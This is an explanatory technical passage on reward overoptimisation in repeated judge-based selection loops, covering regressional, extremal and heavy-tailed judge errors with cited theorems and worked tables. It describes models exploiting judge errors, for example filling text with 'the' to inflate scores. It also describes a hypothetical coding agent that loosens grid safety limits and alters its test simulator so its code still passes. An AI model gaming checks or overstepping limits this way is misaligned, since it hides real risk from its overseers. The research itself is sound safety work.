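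Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with bell-curve error that had half the standard deviation of true value. True value kept rising as the number of candidates grew to 65,536, the equivalent of eight rounds of best-of-4. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that drawing more candidates never lowers the average true value if true values have upper and lower limits, the error is independent, and the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for a bell curve.

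### Where light tails are not enough

The condition in Theorem 6 excludes errors whose tail falls exactly exponentially. Such an error is light-tailed, but each extra point of error reduces its probability by the same factor, however large the error already is. Good outputs are therefore more likely to pass a high threshold, but raising the threshold further doesn't increase their advantage.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyzes a case with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exponential error. Past a threshold, the average true value stops changing while the score keeps rising.

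True value can stop rising even when it has no upper limit. Li considers bell-curve values with errors from a Gumbel distribution, which has a lopsided bell shape and an exponential upper tail. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's average true value approaches a level Var(V)/b above the base model's average, where b sets the width of the error distribution. If value and error both have a variance of one, that level is 1.28 above the base model's average. With bell-curve error of the same variance, the winner's average true value under best-of-4 selection passes that level in round three and keeps rising.

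The two judges would look equally noisy in an ordinary test because their errors have the same variance. Neither loop falls below the base model, but only one keeps improving. In this setting, random, light-tailed error therefore rules out a loss but does not guarantee unlimited gains.

### When the error depends on true value

The most doubtful assumption is that the judge's errors are independent of the answers' true value. A cautious judge might give excellent answers 8 and terrible ones 5. It scores the best answers too low and the worst too high, so its errors have a negative covariance with true value. A judge that exaggerates differences has errors with a positive covariance.

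If V and X jointly follow a bell curve, this is the only kind of dependence possible. The error is some multiple of true value plus independent noise, apart from a constant. The e^score rule then moves the average of any quantity by t times its covariance with the score:

- true value changes by t·(Var(V) + Cov(V, X));
- error changes by t·(Var(X) + Cov(V, X)).

True value falls if the covariance is below −Var(V). The judge's errors then outweigh the differences in quality, so better answers tend to get lower scores. This can happen only if errors vary more than true values do.

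For example, suppose true value V has a variance of 1, the judge's error X has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5. Each round then raises the average score by 2 points and lowers true value by half a point. This judge would pick the better of two base-model outputs only 38.5% of the time, so a small comparison with human judgements could reveal the problem before the first round. As long as value and error jointly follow a bell curve, a judge that starts out better than chance never makes the model worse, however many rounds the developer runs.

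Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the same setting with a rising score threshold. As the threshold m grows, the average true value of the outputs above it approaches

m · (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2·Cov(V, X)),

with averages of zero before selection. If the covariance is zero, the fraction is the real share s. They assume that true values vary more than errors, which rules out the harmful case above because the covariance then cannot be as low as −Var(V).

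Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a negative covariance helps true value and a positive one hurts it. This is correct when comparing outputs with equally high scores, but a developer usually fixes the number of rounds instead, and then the result can reverse. The table shows one round of the e^score rule with Var(V) = 1 and Var(X) = 0.25.

| Covariance | Gain in score | Gain in true value | Real share |
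|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 80% |
| +0.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 71% |

Selecting with the cautious judge in the first row produces the smallest gains in true value, though its scores measure those gains accurately. The gains are largest with the exaggerating judge in the last row, which also overstates them the most. The order is the same after one round of best-of-4, with gains in true value of 0.89, 0.92 and 0.97 for the three judges.

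### Scores that no longer rank the best outputs

The judge can seem to lose its accuracy even when selection keeps working. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, among outputs scoring above the threshold, the correlation between score and true value approaches zero as the threshold rises, whatever the covariance. In the standard example, where V and X are independent and have equal variance, the correlation is 0.71 over all outputs, 0.30 among the top 1%, and 0.19 among the top millionth.

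The top outputs have nearly the same score, but their errors differ, so their true values do too. Small differences in score are therefore weak evidence of which output is better. The e^score rule avoids this in the bell-curve case because it moves the distribution without narrowing it.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign and distinguish it from three others. If true value has no upper limit, "its maximum" in the table means that it grows without limit.

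| Outcome | Score and true value among top outputs | Average true value as selection increases |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stay positively correlated | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Correlation approaches zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

Independent bell-curve error is benign, and exponential error is weak because true value stops rising. The definition of weak only requires true value to stay below its maximum, so it can also cover catastrophic Goodhart, where true value ends no higher than the base model's.

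A developer who checks the judge only on outputs from a late round could easily mistake harmless random error for a broken judge, because the judge's agreement with human raters would be close to chance. Further selection would still raise true value a little. A more direct check is to have people compare outputs from successive rounds, because random error of the kinds described here cannot make later outputs worse on average.

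In experiments, true value sometimes does fall. Gui and colleagues found few such failures, all in code generation, when selecting from real pools of 32 answers, but picking the best of 32 is equivalent to only two and a half rounds of best-of-4. With much stronger selection, Gao and colleagues saw true value, as measured by their gold reward model, rise and then fall while the judge's score kept rising. They concluded that either the noise must break the formula's assumptions or another kind of error was at work, and they thought extremal error was mainly responsible. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested were light-tailed, and suggest that the errors depend on true value. Covariance alone could not explain the fall, because those judges began better than chance, so the dependence would have to take a form that a joint bell curve does not allow.

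## Errors on outputs unlike those the judge learned from

Extremal error, unlike independent random error, can make a model worse than the base model. It grows over successive rounds because each selection moves the model's outputs further from those the judge learned from.

### How the error builds up

Suppose a judge learned from kettle answers of 50 to 300 words. In that range every extra 100 words made an answer one point better, and the judge learned exactly that rule. Above 300 words, every extra 100 words makes an answer one point worse, because readers lose the instructions among the background. The judge has never seen such answers and applies the old rule to them. If the base model writes 200-word answers and each round of selection adds 100 words, the loop runs like this:

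| Round | Words | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 200 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 300 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 400 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 500 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 600 | 10 | 4 |

The judge makes no errors on answers from the base model or from round one, so comparing its judgments with those of human raters at either point would reveal no problem. Given any two answers longer than 300 words, it prefers the worse one. Once answers pass that length, selection lowers their true value as steadily as it raised it before, while the score keeps rising by a point per round.

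Real answers differ in many ways besides length. A judge will overrate some unfamiliar features and underrate others, but these mistakes don't cancel out over many rounds, because selection removes answers with underrated features and multiplies those with overrated ones. Answers in later rounds therefore increasingly share the features the judge overrates most.

### A gold model in place of human raters

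Measuring this effect takes far more ratings than researchers can afford to collect from people. Gao and colleagues therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true value of each answer. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. As judges, the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

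They then selected answers with each judge, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score as the model moved away from the base model. They measured distance as d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the base model's average gold score to zero. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d);
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d).

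The constant α sets how fast true value rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains shrink with distance. Earlier sections used β for the weight of a KL penalty, which is a different quantity.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per request, and its predictions agreed with their later results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the base model, where its slope is infinite.

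Both curves have a peak, where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), with a true value of α²/(4β).

True value is back at the base model's level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β·log d, which gives a peak at

d = e^(α/β − 1), with a true value of β times that distance.

This formula returns to the base model's level at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Past that point both formulas fall without limit, although no experiment can confirm this at unlimited distance.

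Gao and colleagues link α to regressional error and β mostly to extremal error. The judge's score grew roughly in proportion to d. If the judge made only independent random errors, true value would also follow a straight line but rise less steeply, so they attribute the difference between the slope of the judge's score and α to regressional error. They expect the downward bend in true value to come from the judge's failures on unfamiliar outputs.

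The effect of judge size fits this explanation. Larger judges had smaller values of β, as would be expected if they scored unfamiliar outputs more accurately, while α stayed nearly constant in reinforcement learning. The explanation remains an interpretation, because the curves show how far true value fell but not which outputs the judges got wrong.

### The curve in rounds

To apply the reinforcement learning curve to a loop, suppose the judge never changes, each round moves the model by 2 units of d, and these distances add up. Gao and colleagues make the last assumption when they extend their formula to judges retrained between rounds. The constants here, α = 1 and β = 0.3, are invented for illustration.

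| Round | Distance d | True value above the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 30 | −0.6 |

The first round produces just over half of all the improvement this loop will ever make. True value peaks soon after round five and is back at the base model's level after round 14. It stays within 0.2 of the peak from round four to round seven, so a developer who stops a round early or late loses little. The danger is that the developer may not notice the peak has passed, because the judge's score keeps rising throughout.

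The peak distance depends exponentially on α/β, so reducing β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from round five to round ten. A modest improvement in the judge could therefore double the number of useful rounds.

Repeated best-of-4 moves the model more slowly. If each model copies the kept answers exactly, d grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. With the same invented constants, the best-of-n formula gives a result that peaks at 0.83 around round three, falls to 0.15 after round eight and drops just below the base model after round nine. The constants have different roles in the two formulas, so these figures don't show which method is safer.

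A KL penalty does not remove the peak in true value. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty made true value level off earlier but did not raise the true value reached at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. The penalty protects even less when it is measured from the latest model instead of the starting one.

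### Later experiments

The same rise and fall appears when training uses no separate judge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on pairs of a better and a worse answer. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. As KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. With weak KL penalties, the models often performed best after only a quarter of the training data.

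The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the form that fitted best-of-n, did about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than for either exact formula. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest hardly declined under one of the three training methods. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem, so length cannot have been the only feature involved.

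Rafailov and colleagues also give a small example of how training can raise the probability of outputs that do not appear in the training data. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one comparison that favours A over B and one that favours B over A. A model that always writes C satisfies the training objective as well as one that writes A half the time and B half the time, because no comparison in the data involves C.

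Both of these studies used models that are now old and small. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with chat models judging creative writing. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and learned from readers' votes on Reddit stories. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a verdict immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

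On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the other judges did at every size. But the models trained with them reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues rated the models on an Elo scale, which converts the results of pairwise comparisons into points. Models trained with reasoning judges fell an average of 130 points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others.

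One 4-billion-parameter model, trained with a reasoning judge of the same size, peaked at 803 points before dropping to 501. A model trained with an off-the-shelf version of that judge, which had not been trained to judge stories, had 542 points at the same stage. In a separate test, training with a version of the reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better model than training with a later version that was 82.3% accurate. Accuracy on familiar outputs is therefore a poor guide to how many rounds a judge can be used for.

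The two experiments' results seem to conflict on how the size of the model in training affects when it peaks. Gao and colleagues found that models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues found that, with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter model peaked at around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter model at around step 130. The results may be compatible, because a larger model could reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

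A gold model also has weaknesses, because it too learned from ordinary outputs and has to score unfamiliar ones. In one setting, when a model reached its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. Human readers might have placed that peak earlier. The gold model also scores outputs without reasoning, so it may favor the same outputs as other judges that don't reason. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare the two kinds of model, those trained without reasoning won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

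Training the judge on more comparisons can let a model move further from its base model before its quality peaks. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) finds this in a clean test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

### Why light tails do not prevent the fall

Light-tailed errors can still cause this fall if they depend on true value, as Kwa and colleagues suspect they do in real reward models. In their example, true value V follows a standard normal distribution. The judge's error has a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value, so the judge never systematically favours good or bad answers.

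Strong selection still picks mostly mediocre answers. A score of 6 requires either an answer worth 6, which is about a one-in-a-billion chance, or an answer in the middle band with an error of 5 or more, which is millions of times more common. Kwa and colleagues state that average true value returns to zero, the base model's level, as selection increases. With bell-curve errors the limit is 1, the top of the band, because better answers within the band need a smaller error to reach a high score. The example still proves their main point, since true value would have grown without limit if the bell-curve errors had been independent of it.

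Suppose instead that the judge is erratic only about fairly poor answers, those with true values between −2 and −1. This small change produces a real loss. The table shows the average true value under the e^score rule with many candidates.

| Round | Error-free judge | Erratic between −1 and 1 | Erratic between −2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.49 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.63 | −1.21 |
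| Limit | None | 1 | −1 |

The judge in the last column would do well in an ordinary test. Its scores correlate at 0.80 with true value over the base model's answers, compared with 0.71 for a judge whose error is independent and varies as much as true value. The first round also improves the model, but by the second round most selected answers are poor ones that scored high by luck. Best-of-n has the same limits, but with few candidates it takes more rounds to approach them.

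Extremal error can arise without heavy tails when unfamiliar answers are mostly poor and the judge scores them erratically. Enough selection will then fill the model's output with these answers. Kwa and colleagues suggest something similar for real reward models, where outputs with large errors may trigger features that people dislike. They add that nobody yet understands well why such outputs have low value.

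### How large the loss can become

The damage depends partly on what the judge leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a world with several features people value and an objective that covers only some of them. The features compete for limited resources. By their Theorem 1, if optimisation settles at some point, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could still raise its score by moving resources from an omitted feature to one the objective covers.

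Suppose answers about descaling a kettle have a limit of 200 words, and the judge gives no credit for a warning against mixing descaler with bleach. Replacing the warning with something the judge rewards could raise an answer's score, so repeated selection tends to remove the warning.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss can exceed any chosen amount. An omitted feature must be able to fall far enough, and any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the second condition can follow from diminishing returns, where each extra unit of a feature adds less value relative to the resources it uses. In their example, a website's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, varied content and the well-being of the community. If the objective includes only two of these, total value eventually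 falls below its starting level, whichever two are chosen.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the second condition alone does not guarantee a loss, because an omitted feature may already be near its minimum. In one of his examples, true value is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. Maximizing only x leads to x at about 4.25 and y at zero. This raises true value slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, if both features started at 2, but lowers it from 6 to about 4.25 if both started at 3.

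For a judge loop, this means the same judge could improve a weak base model and damage a strong one. Neth also points out that the condition excludes any measure of value with a lowest possible level, even though optimising the wrong objective can still do serious harm in such cases. If true value has a lowest level, the loss relative to the base model is limited. Exact copying limits it further, because the loop can never do worse than the worst answer the base model could already give.

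### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when optimising a fixed objective leads to disaster. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with random controls falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal could rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between these two.

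Their Theorem 1 gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that an objective must contain to avoid this, which is D/p. A capable agent has some average chance of bringing about each outcome across the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these averages. D is a KL divergence that grows as the results of pursuing a random goal get worse compared with the threshold.

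For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, the level for a random goal (with a small allowance for variation) is 0.01, and p is one in a million. Then D is 2.3 bits, so the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, and Gao and colleagues trained each of their judges on at most 90,000 comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger in practice.

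The theorem makes several assumptions:

- nobody updates the objective after the agent starts learning about its environment;
- the objective depends only on outcomes, however the agent brings them about;
- the agent finds the course of action with the highest expected score;
- the value of an outcome is independent of how attainable it is and of the value of other outcomes.

A loop with an unchanged judge meets the first assumption. Whether it meets the second depends on what the judge scores. If the judge scores single answers and only the text matters, the model can produce any outcome by writing it. Pursuing a random goal then produces a random text, which is no worse than a text written at random, so there is no gap between the two levels and the theorem does not apply.

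This concern applies more naturally to agents that a judge scores by their results. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages a power grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger shutdowns and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Its reward rises along with the risk of a major blackout.

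The assumption that values are independent is harder to defend for judges built from language models, which can generalise from one case to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value and argue that the requirement would often remain just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. But a language model also learns a lot about human preferences from its original training text. That information counts towards the theorem's requirement, so the number of comparisons alone understates how much information such a judge contains.

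Full optimisation is the least realistic assumption for a loop, since even ten rounds of best-of-4 fall far short of finding the best of all possible texts. Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for limited optimisation. Under a mild condition, however little information an objective is allowed to contain, some objective within that limit improves on acting without any knowledge when it is optimised to some particular strength.

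Under the e^score rule, the number of rounds multiplies the score, and their measure of strength multiplies it in the same way. Their result therefore resembles the early, rising part of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured. The result does not guarantee that a particular judge will improve a particular base model, and a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop.

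## Rare, very large errors

Most of the errors discussed so far are light-tailed, meaning that the judge almost never overrates an answer by many times its usual error. But some judges may make errors that large. For example, a program that scores code by its speed might divide by a running time close to zero and produce an enormous score. If huge errors are common enough, a few answers can account for most of the average score, and selection then mostly finds those answers instead of good ones.

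### What counts as a heavy tail

Kwa and colleagues use the standard definition. An error X is heavy-tailed if, for every a > 0,

e^(a·x) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows.

The probability of an error above x therefore falls more slowly than any exponential. The examples here use a Pareto distribution with index 3, where

P(X > x) = x^(−3) for x of at least 1.

These errors average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.87. One in a thousand is above 10, and one in a million is above 100. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation, about one in 10^22 would be above 10.

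If texts have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so a judge's errors on them have a largest value and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve describes it well over its range.

### A much higher score for almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that if the original distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, some new distribution has an average score above any chosen level and a KL divergence from the original below any chosen positive amount, however small.

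The proof constructs such a distribution from a high score t and a smaller number c. It raises the total probability of scores above t to c/t and lowers the probability of all other scores to compensate, keeping the relative probabilities within each group the same. A share c/t of outputs now scores more than t, so the average rises by about c or more.

For Pareto scores with index 3 and c = 10, the results are:

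| Threshold t | New share of outputs above t | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

The rise is about 15 instead of 10 because Pareto scores above a threshold t average 1.5t. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, even a rise of 10 requires at least 50 nats.

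The cost is so low because KL divergence counts only the logarithm of how much more likely an output has become. At t = 10,000, outputs above the threshold become a billion times more common, but the logarithm of a billion is only about 21. Multiplying by their new share of 0.1% gives about 0.02 nats. In general, the cost is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1/P(U > t)).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than the threshold t, so the selection needed for the same rise shrinks to zero as t increases. For an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, and the selection needed settles at a fixed level. For a bell curve, the logarithm grows with t², so a higher threshold requires more selection for the same rise.

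The average can also grow without limit while the divergence shrinks toward zero. If the new share above t is t^(−0.8) instead of c/t, setting the threshold t to ten billion raises the average by 150 points, with a divergence of about half a millionth of a nat.

If true value is light-tailed, it can account for almost none of this rise. By Theorem 2, a light-tailed quantity can rise only a little when the divergence is small. For example, if true value follows a bell curve, 0.02 nats can change its average by at most 0.2 standard deviations. A model whose score rises this much with almost no gain in true value would be a case of catastrophic Goodhart.

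Theorem 3 extends the result from score distributions to language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the judge scores only the finished text. The proof uses a new distribution of texts in which every text that scores above t is more likely by the same factor. This distribution determines the new model's next-token probabilities. Texts with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the models is no larger than the divergence between their score distributions.

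### Whether training would find such a model

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that such models exist, but not that training would produce one. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think score and divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, in which case true value might grow too.

The theorems show that when scores are heavy-tailed, no model is best under a KL penalty, whatever the penalty's weight. Another model can always achieve a higher penalized score, because it can gain more points with less divergence.

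Under a fixed limit on divergence, Kwa and colleagues think true value would probably end up near the base model's level, though they do not prove this. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the judge's errors, and how large those errors are. Seeking larger errors uses up some of the permitted divergence, so the model must either exploit errors less often or give up some quality. Once the average score is high, giving up quality lowers it far less than exploiting errors less often would.

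Kwa and colleagues also produced the effect in a training run. They used a reward model's score as a stand-in for true value, and made the judge's score by adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, automatically adjusting the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it filled its text with the word, and its score from the judge passed a billion. They note that the result depends on the training settings, and that limiting the scores would have prevented it.

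### What selection does with heavy-tailed error

Theorem 5 concerns selection itself. It assumes that:

- true value V and error X are independent;
- V has a finite average;
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them is usually responsible for nearly all of it;
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero for some p above 1.

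Under these assumptions, the average true value of outputs scoring above a threshold returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises.

Suppose true values follow a standard bell curve, errors follow the Pareto distribution with index 3, and the threshold is 20. An average output, with a true value of 0, passes only if its error is above 20, which has a probability of one in 8,000. An output could also pass with a true value of at least 5 and an error of 15 or more. Errors of 15 or more are more common, but outputs that good are so rare that the combination is about 1.5 million times less likely than an error above 20.

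Moderately good outputs are common enough to matter, but a high threshold gives them little advantage. At a threshold of 20, an output worth 2 passes if its error is above 18, which is only 1.37 times as likely as an error above 20. At a threshold of 200, it passes if its error is above 198, which is 3% more likely than an error above 200. As the threshold rises, this advantage disappears, so the outputs that pass have nearly the same mix of true values as the base model's outputs. With bell-curve errors, the advantage keeps growing as the threshold rises.

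*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* reaches the same conclusion for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and power-law errors. As selection becomes stricter, average true value first rises, then falls sharply back to its level without selection. The paper also shows that score and true value can become negatively correlated among the top outputs, so that worse outputs tend to score higher. For example, when errors follow a Pareto distribution with index 3, errors above any level average 1.5 times that level. If the threshold is 20, outputs worth 0 need errors above 20 to pass. Those errors average 30, so these outputs score 30 on average. Outputs worth 2 need errors above 18, which average 27, so they score 29 on average.

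The condition on the tail of V matters because a very high score usually means a very good output if true value and error both follow power laws and true value has the heavier tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves that the correlation between score and true value approaches one in that case. If the error has the heavier tail but is usually small, the harm may appear late. In one of the paper's examples, it begins only around the top one in four million outputs, or about eleven rounds of best-of-4.

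### Heavy-tailed error in a best-of-4 loop

Suppose selection runs for several rounds, true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the judge's errors follow a Pareto distribution with index 3, shifted down by 1.5 so that they average zero. The judge stays the same in every round, and each model copies the kept answers exactly.

| Round | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
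| Base model | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 136 | 0.04 |

After ten rounds the model has lost almost all its improvement but is no worse than the base model. If the errors had followed a bell curve with the same variance, true value would have risen by 3.68. The judge would have done well in a test on the base model's answers, where its scores have a correlation of 0.76 with true value.

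In the long run, each round multiplies the score by about 1.6, the cube root of four, because T rounds of best-of-4 pick the best of 4^T answers and the largest of n Pareto errors with index 3 grows in proportion to n^(1/3). The remaining improvement in true value shrinks by about 37% per round. Gui and colleagues derive a similar rate for Student-t errors, whose tails follow a power law, when true values have an upper and a lower limit. In their result, the remaining improvement shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν), where N is the number of candidates and ν is the index of the error's tail.

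The fall can therefore be slow to appear when the tail is only slightly heavier than exponential. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues found that true value rose and then fell for every tail index from 2.5 to 6. With an index of 30, it was still rising at 512 candidates, even though it must eventually return to the base model's average. Five rounds of best-of-4 select more strongly than that experiment did, so a loop could pass a peak that an ordinary best-of-n test would never reach.

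In the simulation by Kwa and colleagues, true value kept rising when errors followed a bell curve. They also tested lognormal errors and two kinds of Student-t errors, each with two distributions of true value. In five of these six cases, true value began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 candidates, or roughly three to five rounds of best-of-4. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its average is infinite, true value never rose much above its starting level.

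Not all heavy tails make scores grow this quickly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study tails that fall like e^(−x^θ), which are heavy when θ is below 1. They show that the largest of n such values grows like (ln n)^(1/θ). For a best-of-n loop with exact copying, the growth of the judge's largest errors is as follows:

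| Upper tail of the error | Long-run growth over T rounds |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | Proportional to √T |
| Exponential | Proportional to T |
| e^(−√x) | Proportional to T² |
| Pareto with index 3 | Multiplied by n^(1/3) each round |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for tails like the third one. Their result limits how fast the score can grow, but it does not guarantee that true value is preserved. If errors with this tail are independent and true value follows a bell curve, Theorem 5 applies, and average true value still returns to the base model's level under strong enough selection.

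A developer may be able to notice heavy tails from the scores alone. With bell-curve scores, each round of best-of-n adds less to the average score than the one before. In the Pareto example, the gains grow from 1.3 points in the first round to 4.9 in the fifth. Accelerating scores are a warning sign, but they could have other causes because real training does not copy the selected outputs exactly. In this example, the acceleration becomes clear only in round three, when true value has already started to fall.

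The large-K formula for the e^score rule does not apply here, because it requires the average of e^score to be finite, and heavy-tailed scores make that average infinite. Adding candidates therefore does not make the result converge. The rule still works with a fixed number of candidates. Once large errors are common, it behaves much like best-of-n, because the top score usually leads by a wide margin.

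### When the largest errors fall on the worst outputs

If error and true value are independent, heavy tails can cancel the improvement from selection, but in the examples so far they leave true value no lower than it started. Dependence can make the result worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example where true values have an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0. An output of value v has an error above x with probability

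e^(−v·(x^k − 1)) for x of at least 1.

The errors then follow a Pareto distribution with index k across all outputs, but the largest errors occur almost only on nearly worthless outputs. With k = 3, the probability of an error above 10 is about 37% for an output worth 0.001 and e^(−999) for an output worth 1.

As the score threshold m rises, the average true value of the outputs above it approaches m^(−k), falling towards its minimum of zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. For outputs scoring above 100, the average true value is about one millionth with k = 3 and one hundred-millionth with k = 4.

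This comparison holds the score fixed, but a developer usually fixes the number of rounds. About one output in a million scores above 100 when k = 3, and about one in a hundred million when k = 4, so reaching the same score requires far stronger selection with the lighter tail. In both cases, the average true value of the selected outputs is about equal to the fraction selected, so the lighter tail gives a worse result at the same score. When the fraction selected is the same, the tail index makes no difference in the long run, and each round of best-of-4 divides the average true value by about four.

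*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* also gives an example in which the errors depend on true value and the loss has no limit. True values are zero or lower. The errors have the same variance and average zero at every true value, but their tails are slightly heavier for worse outputs. As selection becomes stricter, more of the selected outputs come from the true values with the heaviest tails, and the average true value of the selected outputs falls without limit.

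In that example, comparing the judge's average error or variance on good and bad outputs would not reveal the problem. But the tails of the error distributions differ so little in thickness that the worst outputs dominate the selection only when it is extreme.

### Measurements of real judges

The most direct measurements come from Kwa and colleagues, who tested two reward models in 2024: an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia, with 1.4 billion parameters, and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Both models first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B.

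They looked at the shape of each distribution. For Starling, they also used the Hill estimator, which measures how far the highest scores extend beyond a cutoff. If the estimate stays stable as the cutoff changes, the tail may follow a power law whose index is one divided by the estimate.

The Pythia model's scores for random text looked close to a bell curve. Starling's scores for Llama's text did too, and their Hill estimate never settled. Starling's scores for random text were less clear. Their Hill estimate was about 0.20 at high cutoffs but fluctuated at lower ones. A stable estimate of 0.20 would indicate a power law with index 5, but Kwa and colleagues considered the fluctuating result consistent with a light tail. They gave more weight to the results for Llama's text because a chat model is a more realistic base model than a source of random tokens.

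Random samples rarely contain the most extreme scores, so the researchers also used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly changes tokens to raise the score. After 1,000 steps, the best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A model that wrote this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. The search therefore found none of the enormous scores, reachable with little divergence, that Theorem 1 requires.

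These results have several limits:

- Kwa and colleagues measured scores, not errors. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, but heavy-tailed errors and true values could in principle cancel out.
- A sample of 16,000 texts contains scores about as extreme as those selected by seven rounds of best-of-4, so it says little about longer loops.
- The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible token sequences.
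- Both models are old and small by current standards, and neither is a chat model instructed to act as a judge.

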